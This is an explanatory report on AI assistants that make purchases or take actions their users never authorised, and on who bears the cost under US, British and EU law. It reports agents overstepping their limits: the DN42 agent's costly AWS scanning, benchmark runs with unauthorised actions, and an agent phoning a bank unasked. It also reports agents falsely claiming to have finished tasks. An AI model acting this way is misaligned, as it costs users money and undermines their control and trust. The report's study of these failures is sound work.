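The cloud bill of May 2026 is easier to trace, though the evidence supports less of the story than the headlines suggest. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes the events on DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. On 9 May, an account that introduced itself as a friendly AI agent asked the network's volunteers to register it. It said its user wanted an index of the network and had given it a key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power.

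The agent then rented powerful machines and proposed to scan the network every hour at 100 gigabits per second. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026) notes that the range it wanted to scan has about 2¹²⁰ addresses, too many for any hardware to get through. About a day later, the operator stopped the agent, complaining of "much charges on card". An email to the network's mailing list then gave the bill as $6,531.30 and asked for cryptocurrency donations.

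The operator later reported that AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894, or 29% of the original, according to Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents. The operator also said the agent had run up the bill by deploying the same template repeatedly, creating another set of machines and other services each time. The agent's messages had suggested a different cause.

Both sums come from the operator, who was asking strangers for money when the first one appeared. Kelly notes that the agent's original request requires a sign-in to view and that the email is missing from the public archive, so outsiders can't easily check either. One DN42 participant suspected a scam from the first message but didn't see what anyone would gain from it. The story may well be true, but the $6,531 loss is unconfirmed, and the operator later revised that figure.

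Even at face value, this is only partly a case of overreach. The operator had asked for an index and supplied an AWS key, so some spending was part of the job. After stopping the agent, the operator planned to start a smaller one with a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second, a thousandth of the speed the first had proposed. The operator evidently wanted a scan, contrary to the full headline of *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network*, which ends "Nobody Asked It to Scan". But the operator apparently hadn't approved the scale.

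The volunteers may also have added to the bill. Lan Tian writes that they silently agreed to waste the agent's tokens and AWS resources, which they did partly by asking it for pointless calculations. Nobody has worked out how much this added to the cost. "Bankrupted" also looks like an exaggeration, given the operator's plan to start another agent.

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) opens with a larger bill. A three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 for a single day after attackers stole its access keys and used them to run Claude models. The keys permitted far too much, as in other cases of excess authority, but no assistant exceeded its instructions. A careless count of agents that ran up large bills could easily include both cases.

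### Why the cases don't add up to a rate

Calculating a rate would require the number of unwanted purchases and the total number of purchases assistants make, and neither is public. Someone who loses $10 may get a refund from the shop or not bother to ask, and nobody else hears about it. A strange or funny case can spread around the world, particularly if the user has an audience. Fowler lost $31.43 and wrote about it in a national newspaper.

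Companies that run assistants receive complaints but publish no count of disputed purchases. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts*, banks have noticed agents doing more in accounts than customers requested, though the reports do not show that anyone lost money.

Public accounts also tend to omit the information needed to explain a mistake. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing reporting relies largely on public data and so excludes sensitive material, such as the agent's reasoning and browser history. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell why Operator didn't ask before ordering the eggs.

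Searching social media yields many more cases but doesn't solve the problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI. The model identified 4,367 posts (2.7%) in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect, for example by doing more than it was asked or falsely claiming to have finished.

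The 2.7% is a share of posts rather than tasks, and someone might use an agent a thousand times and post only about the time it deleted something. Nearly three-quarters of the failure posts came from three communities centred on coding, so they are little help in judging how agents behave when shopping. The model also missed roughly a third of the failures that human readers found. Mittal and colleagues used the posts to identify the kinds of failure that exist, not to measure how common failures are.

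They then questioned 73 experienced users, who often failed to remember problems until they read concrete examples. The failures these users considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. If that is true of unauthorised purchases, the public record could be missing some of the worst ones. A card alert makes an unexpected grocery order obvious, but a needlessly expensive hotel room looks much like the one the user wanted.

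The number of users is better known, at least for Muse. Meta reported in October 2026 that people had set up more than 10 million accounts, and it has also said that over a quarter of users have bought something through the assistant. If both statements describe the same group, users have made at least 2.5 million purchases. The best-documented unwanted purchases, Fowler's eggs and Benning's bikini, were made by other assistants. But most people for whom Muse bought the wrong thing would have had no reason to tell a reporter, so we can't conclude that it almost never does.

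### How agents behave in controlled tests

In a test, researchers know how many errands there were and what the user had allowed, so they can calculate how often assistants exceed their instructions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) started with 44 real cases of agents doing so, drawn from news reports, social media, legal and policy documents, and research. These cases are separate from METR's collection, which also has 44. Earlier benchmarks, such as ToolEmu from 2023, mostly measured whether an agent caused harm, so an agent could do something nobody had authorised and still pass.

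The researchers turned each case into a task with simulated services and files, then varied these to produce 286 tasks, including 34 on buying or selling and 26 on travel. For each task they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as finishing, and at least one action the user hadn't authorised. The software didn't block the unauthorised actions, but the agent could always finish the task without them. Another model played the user, who answered only when the agent got in touch and refused permission for anything outside the instruction.

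Four models attempted each of the 286 tasks at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software through which a model uses tools), for a total of 6,864 runs. The agent took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs, and the rate for particular combinations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. In about 75% of runs, the agent finished the task without taking an unauthorised action.

Agents overstepped in 1,209 of the 6,327 runs they completed, or 19.1%. This is almost the same as the overall rate, so a finished task wasn't a sign of good behaviour. A user who checks only whether the job is done would miss most of the problems.

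| Runs compared | Share with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| Agent asked the user something before finishing | 14.0% |
| Agent didn't ask before finishing | 21.6% |
| Ordinary pressure, such as a vague request | 23.5% |
| Malicious text planted in the task | 17.6% |
| The unauthorised action would cause direct harm | 17.9% |
| It would cause no direct harm | 20.8% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
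| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |

The differences for harm and reasoning effort could be due to chance. The difference between ordinary pressure and malicious text probably isn't, and it matters for errands because protection against scam websites would not address ordinary pressures. In the test, these included ambiguous phrases, conflicting goals, and outdated instructions. The request to "find" eggs was arguably ambiguous, and Heyneman's instructions about Davos may have contained conflicting goals.

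Agents that asked the user overstepped less often, but this doesn't prove that asking was the reason. Zhang and colleagues caution that their simulated user had a fixed intention, whereas real people may change their preferences, be unavailable, or be influenced by how an agent words its request. Agents that contacted a user who would always refuse still overstepped at a rate of 14%. Some presumably asked about one thing and then overstepped on another.

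The 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday use. Every task contained some pressure to overstep, and 118 of the 286 contained malicious text, which is absent from most shopping trips. These conditions probably raised the figure. But the researchers counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance, so other unwanted actions didn't affect an agent's score. Runs also ended after about five minutes, too soon to catch anything that goes wrong overnight.

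Yan scripted the unrequested actions in an experiment, including a call to an airport and a look at the user's bank activity, to see whether people would object. These made up 39% of all the actions, but that figure doesn't measure how often an assistant would choose to do such things.

### Asking less when acting

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether models ask when they should, using 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases and similar tasks. Ten models were shown an instruction and a proposed action, and chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Many scenarios came in pairs that were meant to differ in only one respect. In one pair, the proposed calendar change was the same, but the user had requested it in one scenario and had asked only for a report on conflicts in the other.

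When the instruction no longer requested the action, the share of trials in which the models chose to take it fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, depending on the model. This is encouraging because the change in instruction is roughly the difference between asking an assistant to buy eggs and asking it to look up their price.

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as real tasks with simulated tools, without showing them the proposed action. Every model asked the user less often than before. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but stopped to ask in only 4.2% of the tasks. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the share fell from 40% to 6.7%. A model might therefore object to an unrequested order when someone describes it, yet place the same order without asking while carrying out a task.

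The experiment doesn't show what caused the drop. The second version hid the proposed action, required a different kind of answer and never mentioned permission, and any of these could be responsible. Still, a company that tests an assistant by asking what it would do may overestimate how often the assistant will check with users.

People don't fully agree on what counts as overstepping, so an overreach rate depends partly on who decides what the user would have minded. Three computer science students labelled the scenarios. In the twelve where the user hadn't requested the action, about half of their votes were still for going ahead, and the majority favoured it in eight of them.

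Which assistant appears most cautious also depends on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, overstepping in 10.5% of runs at high effort in OpenAI's own harness. In Pochampally's scenarios, the same model chose to act in 54.8% of cases where most of the students wouldn't have, compared with 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Models did much better when the rules were explicit. Pochampally gave three of them written policies that settled each decision, and they scored between 97.3% and 100%. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a problem for researchers, because a test that spells out the limits measures whether an agent can read them rather than infer them. A user can add "compare prices only, don't order" in a few seconds and remove most of the guesswork, though this isn't a guarantee, as the egg order showed.

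### From missed questions to unwanted orders

In OpenAI's tests, Operator failed to ask for confirmation in 8% of the cases where it should have. That figure covers several kinds of action, so it is not a rate for purchases and bookings alone.

If an assistant places N orders and fails to ask for approval with probability m, it will place N × m orders without approval on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − m)ᴺ, provided that the failures are independent and nothing else stops the order. The user will have wanted many of these orders anyway. The last column of the table assumes that 5% were unwanted, an invented figure. It uses the 2.5 million purchases suggested by Meta's statements to show the scale, not to estimate how Muse behaves.

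| Miss rate | Unapproved orders in one user's 50 | Chance of at least one | Unapproved orders in 2.5 million | Of those, unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4 | 98% | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 39% | 25,000 | 1,250 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 5% | 2,500 | 125 |

At a rate of 8%, someone who orders about once a week would, over a year, almost certainly get an order they hadn't approved, but would have only about an 18% chance of getting one they didn't want. Most users would correctly conclude that the assistant works well for them, but the company would have 10,000 unwanted orders to deal with.

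Misses probably cluster among certain users, which an average miss rate would hide. If an assistant skips the question whenever store credit covers the bill, as Benning suspected of Instinct, someone who often returns clothes could have the problem repeatedly while most users never see it.

The table also shows how little one can infer about the miss rate from the number of published cases. A miss rate of 8% would produce two news stories if one affected buyer in 5,000 told a reporter, but a rate of 0.1% would produce about as many if one in 60 did.

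## Who pays for a purchase the user did not want

In the United States, the user usually pays for an unwanted order unless the shop takes it back. The rules on bank refunds depend less on what the user approved than on whether the user gave somebody the means to pay. Someone who has given an assistant a login or a card has arguably done that, even if the assistant then ignored an instruction not to buy.

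Two US federal regulations, neither written with AI assistants in mind, govern most of these disputes. Regulation E covers electronic payments from bank accounts, including debit card payments, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes both, with official comments on how to interpret them.

### Debit cards and bank accounts

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it (CFPB, *§ 1005.2 Definitions*).

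The definition excludes any transfer by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device, meaning a card, code or other means of access to the account. The exclusion lasts until the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. Under an official comment, the consumer is fully liable if, for example, a family member or co-worker with the device goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The case of an AI assistant that spends $200 when its user allowed $50 looks much the same.

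Disconnecting an assistant in its own app doesn't notify the bank, so a user who wants to end the assistant's authority should tell the bank as well as the assistant.

The exclusion doesn't apply to someone who obtains a card or code through fraud or robbery. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* apply the same protection when a hacker breaks into a company's systems and steals account details that a consumer shared with it. A bank also can't make consumers pay more because they were careless, even if they wrote the PIN on the card. If criminals stole a user's bank login from the company behind an assistant, the payments the criminals made with it should count as unauthorised.

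Liability is harder to determine after a prompt injection, and the CFPB's examples don't settle it. An attacker who uses hidden text to make an assistant buy something may never get hold of the card or login. The user gave those to the assistant willingly, so a bank could argue that the exclusion applies. The user could respond that the attacker, not the assistant, initiated the payment, and that they gave the attacker nothing.

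### Credit cards

Under Regulation Z, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. According to an official comment in the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, the cardholder owes nothing for an unauthorised online order placed with only the details printed on the card.

Regulation Z's limits on a cardholder's liability apply only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Actual authority is what the cardholder allowed. Implied authority covers what reasonably goes with it, such as paying the delivery fee on an order. Apparent authority is what the cardholder's conduct leads an outsider to believe was allowed. State or other applicable law determines whether any of these existed.

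A 1991 case, *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems*, shows how apparent authority can make a cardholder liable for purchases they did not authorise. Towers had a fuel card for a corporate jet and let a pilot who worked for another company use it only for certain flights. The pilot also bought about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. A federal appeals court held Towers liable because it had voluntarily given the pilot the card and the fuel sellers had no way of knowing about the limit. A shop is in much the same position when an AI assistant makes a purchase against a user's instruction that the shop never saw.

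Fowler, whose assistant ordered eggs when he had asked it to find some, might have had a better argument than Towers. An official comment makes the cardholder liable when someone exceeds their authority, but it describes a person who was given a credit card and permission to buy things with it. Fowler gave Operator a shop login and forgot about the card linked to it. His card issuer could reply that the login created apparent authority and that he benefited from the eggs. Someone who asked for one carton and received forty would have a weaker case, because they did allow a purchase.

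A cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods they didn't accept or that weren't delivered as agreed, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's article on Mondaq. In practice the shop would bear the loss, not the card issuer. A user who refuses an unwanted parcel at the door probably has a better claim than one who opens it, and a much better claim than one who has used the goods.

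### Whether software counts as a person

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, such as a company, government agency or trust. The definition doesn't include software, so a user might argue that the exclusion can't apply because they furnished their card to a program, not a person.

The difficulty is that the same word appears in the first condition for an unauthorised transfer, which requires a person other than the consumer to have initiated it. There are at least three ways to read an ordinary mistake by an assistant:

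| Reading | Who initiated the payment? | Result under Regulation E |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant is a person | The assistant | Excluded, if the user furnished the access device |
| The assistant is the user's tool | The user | Not unauthorised |
| The assistant is its company's tool | The company | Excluded, if the user furnished the access device |

The user tends to lose on all three readings, so the debate about personhood may matter less than it seems. It is probably more useful to argue about whether the user "furnished" an access device. A bank password is plainly a means of access to a bank account, but a grocery password is less clear, because it leads to the account only if the shop has stored a debit card. A user who supplied it to compare prices could say they never furnished an access device. That argument does not help on the second reading, where the payment counts as the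 user's own.

Lawyers and banks disagree about how settled this question is. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* describes disputes between users and their banks as largely settled in the banks' favour, whether the user gave the credentials to a human or to AI. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) is more cautious, although the association's members are banks, which would benefit from that outcome. It calls the application of existing consumer rules uncertain and concludes that consumers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes. The more cautious view seems right, because much depends on words that the CFPB hasn't applied to software.

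The association expected no immediate change in the law, partly because the Trump administration wanted AI agents to flourish. By October 2026, regulators had indicated that the rules on authorisation and liability might need clarifying, according to *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, an update from the law firm Hunton. The regulators had also privately welcomed the banks' restrictions.

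### A debt agreed by message

Regulations E and Z deal with payments. Whether a user owes money that an assistant has promised but not yet paid, as in Heyneman's Davos sponsorship, depends instead on contract law and on agency law, which determines when one party can bind another. Most US states have also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Swiss law might well govern a deal with a Swiss businessman, so this analysis covers how an American court might treat a similar debt.

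The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, finds apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes that someone can act for another party, and that party's own words or conduct caused the belief. Heyneman's instructions apparently ruled out the sponsorship, so the agent had no actual authority to agree to it. But Heyneman had let it contact people and negotiate for him. The businessman had little reason to ask about authority if the messages appeared to come from Heyneman himself, but more reason to ask for confirmation before relying on a promise of $31,000 if they made clear that they came from software.

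The Restatement, however, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them rather than as agents in the legal sense, even when the programs malfunction in unexpected ways. On this view, the program had no authority of its own to exceed, so the message is Heyneman's, as a letter would be if he had let a faulty machine write and post it.

UETA leads to a similar result. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without a person reviewing each step. Parties can form a contract through such agents even if nobody read the terms. Ordinary contract law still determines whether both sides meant to commit themselves and whether the terms were definite enough, so not every automated message is binding.

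UETA also lets people undo some errors, but the rule fits these cases badly. It protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with the other side's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what they received, and not have benefited from it. Someone who types 100 instead of 10 into a website with no review page could use this rule. With a shopping assistant, the user's own software makes the error, and most checkouts show the order before the final click. The rule wouldn't apply to the Davos deal if a human was on the other side.

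Heyneman would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which can release someone from a contract if the other side knew or should have known about the error. That could be hard to show, because a request for a speaking slot at Davos might naturally lead to a sponsorship.

A Canadian case suggests how a tribunal might react to someone who disowns their software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about refunds, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal might have more sympathy for a consumer who disowns their assistant than for an airline, but the person the chatbot misled was also a consumer, and the person who relies on an assistant's promise may be one too.

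### Consent in Britain and the European Union

British and EU law puts more weight on consent. Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. If the payer denies this, the bank must show that the payment was properly authenticated, and a record that the correct credentials were used isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. This looks better for the user than the American exclusion, because giving someone a card does not mean consenting to every payment they make with it.

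Customers must take reasonable steps to keep their security details safe. A customer who breaks this duty deliberately or through gross negligence may have to bear the whole loss. Otherwise, the customer generally bears at most £35 in Britain and €50 in the EU of the loss from a lost, stolen or misused card. Typing a banking password into an assistant is deliberate, so a bank would have a strong argument that the customer should bear the loss. Its argument would be weaker if the customer had only left a card on file with a shop, as millions of people do.

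Apparent authority can also matter in Britain. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between banks and customers, has in some decisions treated payments as authorised because the customer had let someone else use a card, even though that person went further than agreed. A user who taps "approve" in their banking app will struggle to deny consent, although the approval request also gives them a chance to stop the payment.

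European users can generally cancel an online purchase of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so nobody has to work out what the assistant was allowed to do. They may have to pay the return postage. The right doesn't cover perishable food, such as eggs, or hotel rooms, flights and event tickets for particular dates. The United States has no general equivalent for online shopping.

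### What banks and shops put in their terms

Banks have responded to the uncertainty by writing agreements that put the risk on the customer. According to Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, requests from an outside AI tool may count as if they came directly from the customer under terms in force since 24 November 2026. Hunton reports that the full agreement treats every transaction by such a tool as authorised and says customers use the tool at their own risk.

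The terms also make customers responsible when an agent exceeds its mandate, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish report. Customers must withdraw the agent's permission in time, keep proof that they did, and show it to the bank on request. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asks what happens if a customer can prove they told the agent to stop but it carries on. Under the exclusion in Regulation E, the answer depends on whether the customer also told the bank.

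JPMorgan Chase's new agreement likewise treats a customer who gives an agent access as authorising everything it does. Hunton says the agreement takes effect on 1 January 2027, while Realtid reports that the bank changed its terms on 27 October. Both could be right if the bank published the terms before they applied. Citi's customers are responsible for an agent's activity even if someone hacks the agent, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Citi doesn't apply the new terms to its own AI tools, which helps it promote them, though it also has far more control over them.

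These agreements can't remove rights that Regulation E gives consumers. The CFPB's FAQs state that any contract trying to do so violates the law, and Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) also notes that the banks' warnings don't automatically override federal protections. Citi's position on hacking seems particularly doubtful if criminals steal a login and use it themselves, since the FAQs treat a very similar theft as unauthorised. Wells Fargo may ask for proof that a customer withdrew permission, but under the FAQs it must investigate promptly once the customer reports an error, without waiting for further documents. The terms are more likely to hold when an agent misunderstands its user, because Regulation E may not protect that user.

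Target took a similar approach on 22 March 2026. Its terms treat purchases by an agent the customer has authorised as "transactions authorized by you". Target also promises to judge disputes partly by the permissions in effect at the time, so a standing permission the user granted months ago and forgot could count against them. But Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that, according to a spokesperson, customers could return goods bought through Google's Gemini under the shop's usual policy. For most unwanted clothes or gadgets, being able to return them matters more than whether the purchase was authorised.

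A shop can also refuse an assistant that the user has authorised. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon, finding that a user's permission doesn't override the shop's ban, according to Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction*. The ruling covers access to the site, not who pays when an agent orders the wrong thing.

### Card networks and assistant makers

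The big card networks promise that cardholders won't pay for unauthorised transactions, which goes beyond what federal law requires. They also offer chargebacks, which let a card issuer take a disputed payment back from the shop. But the promise to cardholders leaves open whether an assistant's purchase counts as unauthorised. Mastercard gives the example of an agent that buys unwanted blue briefs, and asks whether the shop, the agent's developer or the shopper should pay. It says it is working on an answer with its partners.

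Visa requires companies that enable payments by AI agents to register, verify the user's instruction and apply limits that match it, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. A company that follows these rules probably avoids fines from the network, but its users can still sue it for breaking a contract or exceeding the authority they gave it. The article describes these lawsuits, more than disputes between users and banks, as the real unresolved risk.

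Assistant makers may try to avoid liability for unwanted purchases through their terms, as Instinct does. The user might still have a claim if the company promised to ask before every purchase and its software didn't. OpenAI's admission that Operator had made a mistake would have been useful evidence for Fowler, but few people would go to court over $31.43.

A good argument for making the assistant's maker pay is that the maker can do the most to stop the model from buying the wrong thing. At $200 each, refunding the 10,000 unwanted orders in the earlier illustration would cost $2 million, or 80 cents for each of the 2.5 million purchases. The cost would be lower if shops took most of the goods back. The main objection is that users could blame the assistant for any purchase they regretted. Guaranteed refunds might also make users more careless about permissions. A maker could reduce both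 problems by refunding only purchases that clearly differ from what the user requested.

### American Express's cover for agent errors

American Express has designed its cover in roughly this way. On 14 April 2026 it announced protection against erroneous purchases by registered AI agents, as Fortune (2026) reported. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the cover has several conditions:

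- The customer pays with a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent is registered with the company and uses its developer kit.
- The agent sends American Express a "purchase intent", a record of what the customer wanted to buy, which the customer has authenticated.
- The agent makes an error, such as buying something that differs from this record.
- The customer first tries to return the purchase, where that is possible.

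A successful claim covers the full price and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error. American Express may reject claims based on a subjective request, such as one for the "best" product or a "really nice" one. It can also change the terms or suspend purchases by agents at any time.

The cover would suit someone who asked for size 9 shoes and got size 8. It is less suited to a user who never wanted to buy anything, because there may be no purchase intent to compare with the order. Operator used a card that Fowler had saved with Instacart, so even with an American Express card, the payment would probably have looked like an ordinary customer's, with no record from the agent. The shop deducted the price of Benning's bikini from her store credit, so no card would have been involved. The cover therefore leaves out some of the clearest cases of excess authority.

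American Express's protection against incorrect AI purchases may not have started yet. The company said it would offer the protection "in the future", with a list of registered agents and the full terms to follow. Kiplinger nevertheless calls American Express the only credit card provider currently offering such protection. A user who wants to rely on it should first check that it is available and that their assistant is on the list.

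### The same $200 order paid in four ways

Suppose an American user gives an assistant the logins it needs to compare prices, and it orders $200 worth of clothes without asking. No thief is involved, and the American Express cover doesn't apply. The likely outcome depends on how the assistant paid:

| Payment | Likely result of a dispute | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Uncertain, but the best chance | The user can deny authority or refuse the goods |
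| Debit card | Will probably fail | The bank can argue that the user furnished the means of access |
| Store credit | Depends on the shop | There is no bank or card issuer to dispute the charge with |
| Bank transfer by wire | Will almost certainly fail | A correctly verified order generally binds the customer |

With a credit card, the user can generally withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. With a debit card, the money has already left the account, and a missing $200 could cause other payments to fail. If the bank accepts that the debit was unauthorised, the user's liability can still depend on how quickly they report it. For a lost or stolen card or code, they are liable for up to $50 if they report it within two business days of learning of the loss, and up to $500 if they take longer. If they don't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending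 the statement, they can face unlimited liability for later transfers, as America's Credit Unions' *Back to Basics* explains. A user who reports late could therefore lose the full $200 even if the bank agrees that they didn't authorise the debit.

Regulation E excludes store gift cards from the prepaid accounts it protects, and store credit from a return isn't a bank account, so the user has to rely on the shop's policy and contract law. Even if the shop accepts a return, it will probably refund the purchase as store credit, which the assistant may be able to spend again.

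A wire transfer is the worst of the four for the customer. Under its August 2026 terms, Wells Fargo could hold a customer to a wire that had passed its security checks, even if the customer hadn't authorised it. Those checks can consist of a username and password, which the user may have given the assistant. The customer generally can't cancel the wire either. Regulation E covers ordinary online transfers, so a dispute over one would be more like a debit card dispute, but without the card network's chargeback rules.

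The user should contact the shop straight away, because a return doesn't require anyone to decide whether the assistant had authority. If the shop takes the clothes back for a $10 fee, the user loses $10 with any of the four payment methods, though one of the refunds is in store credit. The user should report the payment to the bank at the same time, since the CFPB doesn't allow banks to require customers to contact the shop before the bank investigates a debit. If the assistant had instead spent the $200 on a non-refundable hotel room, the user would have nothing to return and could easily lose the whole amount, even with a credit card.

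## How banks, airlines and shops treat assistants that log in as customers

In autumn 2026 several large American banks, United Airlines and Amazon went further than making customers responsible for their assistants and tried to keep outside assistants out of customers' accounts. They say this protects customers from actions nobody asked for. It also protects their own business, and it raises the question of whether an assistant needs the provider's permission as well as the customer's to use an account.

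### Recognising an assistant that has the right password

A bank that receives the correct password can't see what the customer asked the assistant to do. If an assistant moves $500 into savings, the bank receives the same instruction whether the customer requested the transfer or the assistant decided on it after reading about interest rates. A senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to tell agents apart and to distinguish an agent the customer authorised from one that has gone rogue, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026). In American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, speakers at an industry conference said one reason is that banks built their fraud and identity checks for humans, not for agents with a customer's own credentials.

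Providers can look for signs that software is using a customer's account. A browser normally sends a short label, the user-agent string, which an assistant can use to identify itself. If the assistant doesn't, the provider can check the network address, since an assistant on a cloud computer connects from a data centre and few customers do. Browser settings and device details form a "fingerprint" that may match a known assistant. Typing speed and pointer movements can also look mechanical.

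None of these signs is conclusive. An assistant in a browser on the customer's own computer shares the customer's IP address and device, so it is harder to spot than one running in the cloud. A customer who uses accessibility software or a company network can look like a machine.

False alarms matter because most logins come from people. Suppose a bank handles a million logins a week, 1,000 of them from assistants, and its detector catches 95% of the assistant logins and wrongly flags 0.5% of the human ones. It would flag 950 assistant logins and 4,995 human logins, so about 84% of the flagged logins would be human. The bank could ask for a code instead of blocking these logins, but an assistant that reads the customer's email might be able to supply it.

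Even a perfect detector would show only that software had logged in. The bank can see the actions the assistant takes, but not the actions the customer intended.

### What banks found in customers' accounts

On 22 October 2026, Axios reported that major US banks were detecting AI agents inside customers' accounts. In many cases, customers had broken their bank's terms by giving their passwords to agents it hadn't vetted. The reporter, Madison Mills, said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that Axios had also found evidence of what looked like agents acting without customers' authorisation. In one example, an agent called a bank to complain without first consulting the account holder.

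That is a fairly mild example. Mills said the agents weren't hacking or emptying accounts, and were largely following their users' instructions. Gulf News adds that there are no confirmed reports of customers losing money. But the phone call shows a limit of blocking logins, because an assistant that can use a telephone can contact a bank without logging in.

Much of the coverage used "unauthorised" in two senses. A bank may call an agent unauthorised because the bank never approved it, even if the customer supplied the password and asked for everything the agent did. A customer would call an action unauthorised if they hadn't asked for it. According to Gulf News, a banking source told Reuters that an agent's activity can't automatically be called unauthorised if the account holder shared the login voluntarily. Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps* describes the agents in general as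 acting without customers' permission, which doesn't fit Mills's account.

The two kinds of permission can come apart in either direction:

| | The provider accepts the assistant | The provider doesn't accept it |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for the action | Muse buys something the user wants from Walmart, a partner of Muse | Most of the activity that Axios described |
| The user didn't ask for it | Operator orders Fowler's eggs through Instacart, a partner of Operator | An agent calls a bank to complain |

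Blocking unapproved assistants affects only the right-hand column, so it wouldn't have stopped the egg order. Within that column, it stops both wanted and unwanted actions.

Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, but a spokesperson said the bank hadn't observed any rogue ones on its platforms. This is only somewhat reassuring, because banks can't reliably tell which agents are rogue.

### How the banks responded

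On 13 October, before the Axios story appeared, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on an earnings call that letting in just any outside agent would be too risky for clients and the bank. "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them," he said, according to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*. Chase told CBS News that customers shouldn't give their passwords to anyone, but that it supports data sharing through open banking providers, which connect apps to bank accounts with the customer's consent.

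Citi also bars outside agents from logging in but lets approved providers retrieve limited information. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human involved when money leaves an account, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

Rick Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, said the company was blocking attempts by major agents, including Muse, in the "tens and twenties" each week. He thinks the number is low because people aren't using agents that way for their finances. That may be right, but Schwab can count only the attempts it recognises, so the figure leaves out any assistant that passes for a customer. Hindustan Times also quotes Wurster telling reporters that Schwab wants "control over authentication and the experience". Authentication is a security concern, but wanting to control the experience sounds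 at least partly commercial.

David Sacks, the White House AI czar, objected to how Axios presented the story. He wrote on X that there was "a world of difference" between agents that users authorise, such as Muse and Instinct, and rogue agents whose actions could amount to cyberattacks. He added that customers who share passwords may break their bank's terms but aren't taking part in an attack.

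This seems right about most of the activity that Axios described. But a bank has to decide whether to allow a login as it happens, when a thief with a stolen password can look much like an assistant with a shared one. The distinction also leaves out an assistant that the user authorised but that then does something else, as Fowler's did when it bought eggs.

Sacks and the banks disagree less than the exchange suggests. Sacks said that banks could restrict agents to read-only access, and that full access with the user's credentials posed a different kind of risk. Citi already permits read-only access through approved providers, and Schwab is developing its own version. They mainly disagree over whether an outside assistant should be able to move money.

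Banks have a financial reason to refuse access to AI assistants. Business Today notes that agents could move customers' idle cash to higher-interest accounts elsewhere. A customer with $10,000 earning nothing could gain $400 a year at 4%, and the bank would lose a very cheap source of funds. Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?* includes AI agents among a series of disruptions that have threatened banks' direct relationship with their customers. Banks can still have genuine security concerns, but they might want to keep out even an assistant that never made a mistake.

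### United's ban

On 11 November 2026, United Airlines announced that it would no longer let outside AI agents book flights for customers. Colhoun's *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings* reports that it was the first major US airline to do so. United's statement, quoted in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, warned that sharing credentials with these assistants could expose sensitive information and "may result in unintended purchases, account changes, or use of MileagePlus miles". These worries are reasonable, but United described them only as possibilities.

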